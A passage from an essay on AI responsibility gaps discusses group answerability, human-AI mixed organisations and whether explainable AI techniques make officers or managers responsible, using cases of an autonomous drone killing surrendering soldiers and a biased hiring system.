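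He then describes a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had obligations to guard against accidents, so each is answerable for the whole crash. Adding testers, regulators and designers doesn't reduce anyone's answerability, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer.

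In the case of the surrendering soldiers, this would make the commander, the programmers, the testers and the officials who bought the drone all answerable for the deaths. It goes further than Himmelreich's view. It also avoids the part of Taylor's dilemma about models that don't apply, because each person is answerable individually, whether or not they share an end or form a group agent.

The problem of costs remains, since none of them is to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap needs more than an absence of responsibility. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap, because we don't need anyone to be. He doubts that a society with a fair system in which people answered for the harms they helped cause would also need blame, except where an inquiry found someone at fault. He complains that few philosophers have explained why a gap would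 be a serious problem, and some deny that it would be.

I think this is the hardest challenge for Taylor, because the second half of the dilemma depends on there being problems that only a stronger kind of responsibility would remove. Relatives who want someone to resent may be disappointed, but if nobody behaved badly, it isn't obvious that they were denied anything they were owed. Sparrow would probably answer that killing people in war is different from a road accident, and that a short statement that everyone did their best is a poor response to such killing.

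Kiener admits that his view creates a dilemma. If hundreds of people are answerable, it isn't feasible to hold them all to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. This gives others permission to demand answers from that person in particular, so singling them out isn't unfair. An army could perhaps do this on behalf of everyone who worked on the drone. Group responsibility would then be a useful way to organise answers, even if Taylor is right that it doesn't remove every drawback.

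### Groups with AI members

The accounts so far treat AI as something that people use. David Storrs-Fox, in the essay on mixed groups from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, considers organisations in which AI systems are members, filling jobs that engineers, managers or inspectors used to hold. If a drone were a member of the army in this sense, its bombing of the soldiers would be the army's own action. The army could then be responsible for it even if no human was, and Storrs-Fox thinks this would help close responsibility gaps.

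Storrs-Fox doesn't think mixed groups of humans and AI are automatically responsible, however. We don't blame a dog for dirtying the carpet, because dogs can't understand morality, and many authors think the same is true of current AI systems. A company can understand morality because its human members do. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is to blame for a particular action only if it was able to apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in the action. A company that replaced too many of its people with AI could therefore, like the dog, not be to blame for what it does.

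Storrs-Fox objects to ignoring the machines and blaming the human members as a group, because the humans might not be a group agent on their own. A company's left-handed employees, for example, don't have goals of their own as left-handed people, and they wouldn't become a separate agent if AI took over all the right-handed employees' jobs. He concludes that we should often require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups of humans and machines, as far as possible. Storrs-Fox also opened the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) conference with a talk on whether such groups can be blameworthy.

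Miller and Wood would both disagree with part of this. Miller denies that AI systems can fully occupy institutional roles, because these roles come with moral rights and duties, and Wood denies that current systems are agents. On their views, the drone is army equipment. Storrs-Fox's condition would still matter, because an army can lose the ability to apply its moral understanding to a strike whether it hands the decision to a member or to a machine.

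The drone that bombs the surrendering soldiers is a difficult case for this condition. It chooses its targets without asking anyone, so no human considers whether these particular soldiers should die. The army's moral understanding could affect the strike only through the rules people set before the drone took off. If those rules are enough to meet the condition, the army may be open to blame for the strike, provided it also did something wrong. If they aren't, the drone's place in the army doesn't make the army blameworthy for these deaths.

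## Would explainable AI make someone responsible?

If blaming groups gives victims little of what they want, another approach is to help an individual meet the conditions for responsibility. Part of the worry about responsibility gaps is that people don't know what an AI system will do. Explainable AI (XAI) techniques are meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. According to *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, the US military research agency DARPA expects such systems to also convey how they will behave in future. If they did, the people who use them might meet the epistemic condition.

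In *Is explainable AI responsible AI?*, published online in April 2024 and in print in 2025, Taylor asks whether existing explainable AI techniques can close the responsibility gap. He finds several significant limits to these techniques but does not dismiss them. He concludes that keeping someone responsible may require different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones that avoid all the problems he identifies.

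### The case for explanations

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make a detailed case that explainable AI could make someone responsible. They imagine a company that lets an AI system decide whom to hire. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. Its developers may have had no way to foresee this, since a system's overall statistics can look fine when it treats some people unfairly. It may also be the least biased system anyone could build, which makes it hard to blame them. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human should often make the final decision, with the AI only giving a recommendation.

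Baum and colleagues argue this is still not enough. Suppose a manager, Herbert, rejects April because the system recommended it. A trustworthy organisation had accredited the system, so Herbert is not to blame for failing to suspect it of bias. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. They compare this to someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. That person may be responsible for flicking the switch, but not for the electrocution.

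Even if the system never uses race directly, an explanation might show that April's university, hobbies and postcode counted most against her. Herbert could then notice that the university is historically Black and her neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system rates similar candidates. If he went ahead without checking, he could be to blame for discriminating.

Explanations matter most when the human and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He could follow the system only when it agrees with him, but then there would be little point in having it. Baum and colleagues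 admit that he might instead rely on either his own judgment or the system's, depending on which has the better track record, though track records can be hard to establish for a task like hiring.

They recommend that systems give reasons for their decisions, as a human expert would. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that led to a decision, from normative reasons, the facts that actually count for or against it. If Herbert knows the system's motivating reasons and how much weight each had, he can judge whether they are good ones.

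This argument fits advisory systems better than it fits LAWS. Baum and colleagues note that a human can at best supervise a lethal autonomous drone and step in, and that there may be no time to explain anything to the supervisor. They would accept some responsibility gaps for self-driving cars if the cars were clearly better than human drivers, but not for LAWS, because they think the stakes are too high.

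### What different techniques can explain

Taylor suggests that different circumstances may call for different techniques. This makes sense if the techniques fail in different ways, and examples from other writers suggest that they do.

One common kind of technique lists the features that most influenced an output. One such method, LIME, described in *Understanding idealization and explainable AI*, builds a simple equation that behaves like the original model for inputs similar to the one in question, then uses the equation to identify the most important features. Baum and colleagues give the example of a system that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture, a mistake that such a list would expose. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that these methods also let developers check whether race or gender unduly affected a decision. But the list describes the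 simple equation, which may differ from the model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) report in *Justifiability and AI* that critics say such approximations merely rationalise a decision after the fact.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different output. In an example from *Freedom under algorithms*, a rideshare driver learns that accepting three more trips during Friday's peak period would have earned a £75 bonus. This explanation is useful to the driver, but counterfactual explanations can be less useful to someone who has to judge whether a decision is right. Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert learning that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The system might have treated the bribe as evidence of bad character, or stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might agree with only one of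 these reasons, and he can't tell from the explanation which one the system used.

Other techniques try to explain a system's behaviour in general. A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, that imitates an opaque system across many cases. Army lawyers could study one before approving a weapon. But *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns that surrogates often miss complicated interactions among features. This is a serious drawback for responsibility because, as Baum and colleagues point out, even a well-tested system can go wrong when features of a situation combine in an unusual way. The surrogate may therefore be least accurate in the cases nobody foresaw.

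Armies could avoid these approximations by using systems that people can follow directly. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* describes software that reasons logically and classifies a vehicle as hostile because it has enemy markings and is in enemy-controlled territory. A user can ask why and see the actual steps. Systems that rely on numerical calculation are harder to explain because the calculation is usually far too complex for a person to follow. An army that insisted on logical steps might have to give up some of the best systems for recognising things in images.

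### An officer and a list of features

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an AI assistant that monitors the area around a military camp. When something enters the outer security perimeter, the assistant shows live footage and the features that contributed most to its threat assessment (the number of objects, their speed and their direction). It can recommend gathering more information, but a human makes the final decision.

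Suppose, in a case that is not Taylor's, that a similar system recommends attacking a group of enemy soldiers. It lists the same features: the group has thirty members, is moving fast, and is heading for the camp. The officer approves the strike, but the soldiers were coming to surrender.

The list may not show what the system actually relied on. If the recommendation depended on something in the background of the image, like the snow behind the wolf, the officer would have spent time checking the wrong things. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, finds a "stability and fidelity gap" in current methods. Their maps of how a system read a scan are highly sensitive to noise, and the methods often give conflicting rationales for the same image. This evidence comes from medicine, but military systems also have to interpret images, often of moving objects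 in bad conditions. The review therefore strengthens Taylor's case against relying on existing techniques, although it doesn't rule out the better ones he thinks we may need.

Even an accurate list is of little use to the officer if it comes too late. If the soldiers will reach the camp in thirty seconds, the officer may have time to read the list but not to check anything. An explanation after the strike could still help investigators find out what went wrong. It could also help the army answer to the relatives, which matters on Coeckelbergh's view that responsibility includes answering to the people a technology affects. But it would come too late to inform the officer's decision to approve the strike, so it can't make the officer blameworthy for acting in ignorance.

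Explanations could also make an officer look more responsible than he or she is. An investigator might see from the records that the system displayed its reasons and the officer clicked "approve", and not ask whether the officer had a real chance to refuse. *Don't blame me* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI need to be able to prevent bad outcomes as well as understand the system, and warns against making them scapegoats.

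Now suppose that the list is accurate and the officer has ten minutes to study it. The list shows why the system reports a threat, but the officer needs to know whether the soldiers are surrendering, and the list includes nothing about that. The system may have checked for a white flag and found none, it may have detected one and given it little weight, or its designers may not have made it check for one. To tell which, the officer would need to know more about how the system works in general.

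The live footage might help the officer more than the list does. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether they let people verify an output, and that explanations can make people more confident without making their judgments more accurate. A list of three sensible-looking features could reassure the officer when he or she should be looking for a flag.

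Even explanations that were perfectly accurate and always arrived in time would sometimes leave nobody to blame. If the explanation contains a clue that something is wrong, a careful officer will investigate and may call off the strike. An officer who carelessly ignores the clue is to blame, so that is an easy case. But if there is no clue, a careful officer will approve the strike, and the soldiers will die although nobody was careless. Explanations can therefore make hard cases rarer, but they don't provide anyone to blame in those that remain.

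Baum and colleagues could reply that the officer at least made an informed decision, knowing the system's reasons and knowing that people approaching a camp sometimes want to surrender. The officer could be responsible for attacking a group that might have been surrendering, even if not for attacking one that actually was. This is close to Himmelreich's view that a commander is responsible for taking a risk, and it would leave relatives who want someone to blame in much the same position.

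### Can people be responsible without explanations?

Filippo Santoni de Sio helped develop a theory of "meaningful human control", which requires an AI system, along with the people and institutions around it, to respond to the relevant human reasons. The theory also requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own responsibility for it. In a 2024 passage quoted in Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), Santoni de Sio says that explainability is an interesting part of a strategy against responsibility gaps but is neither sufficient nor necessary for addressing them.

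The officer's case supports the claim that explainable AI isn't sufficient for responsibility. Wood's anti-tank weapon suggests that it isn't necessary either, since a commander can keep the weapon away from building sites without knowing why it mistakes bulldozers for tanks. Baum and colleagues' point about track records also suggests that people can sometimes make a responsible choice without an explanation. Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that many bodies have argued that weapons should not use unexplainable AI. Such a rule would probably be too strict if responsibility were the only reason for it.

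Kozlovski replies that access to a system's reasons often matters, especially when the system advises a human, as Lavender and Maven do when they recommend military targets. He returns to Herbert's case to show how much responsibility can be missing without an explanation. Herbert isn't blameworthy for the discrimination, because he couldn't have known about it. He can't properly justify the decision to April either, since he is only passing on the system's verdict. It would also be unfair to conclude that he is racist, because the decision didn't reflect his values.

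These views are compatible, since explainability can be useful in many cases without being necessary or sufficient in all of them. Santoni de Sio's main concern is that people will look to technology to solve a problem that is partly about institutions and training. Kozlovski agrees that responsibility is about more than explainability.

Whether an error rate or an explanation is more helpful may depend on what we want someone to be responsible for. Knowing how often a weapon errs may be enough to make a commander responsible for the risk of using it. But an officer who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the people on the screen. To be responsible for that judgment, the officer needs information about this case, and an explanation is one way to get it.

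Babic, Cohen and Savulescu propose a different aim, which they call justifiability. They also use the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. An army might be able to show that the facts supported a strike even if it couldn't say what led the system to recommend it. This wouldn't help the army much in the officer's case, because the most important fact, that the soldiers were surrendering, counted against attacking them.

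Kozlovski's main argument raises a further difficulty. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, yet the options aren't exactly equal. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. An officer weighing a danger to the camp against a danger to civilians may face a similar choice. If the system simply recommends a strike and lists its reasons, the officer may think the reasons settle the matter and not realise there is still a choice to make.
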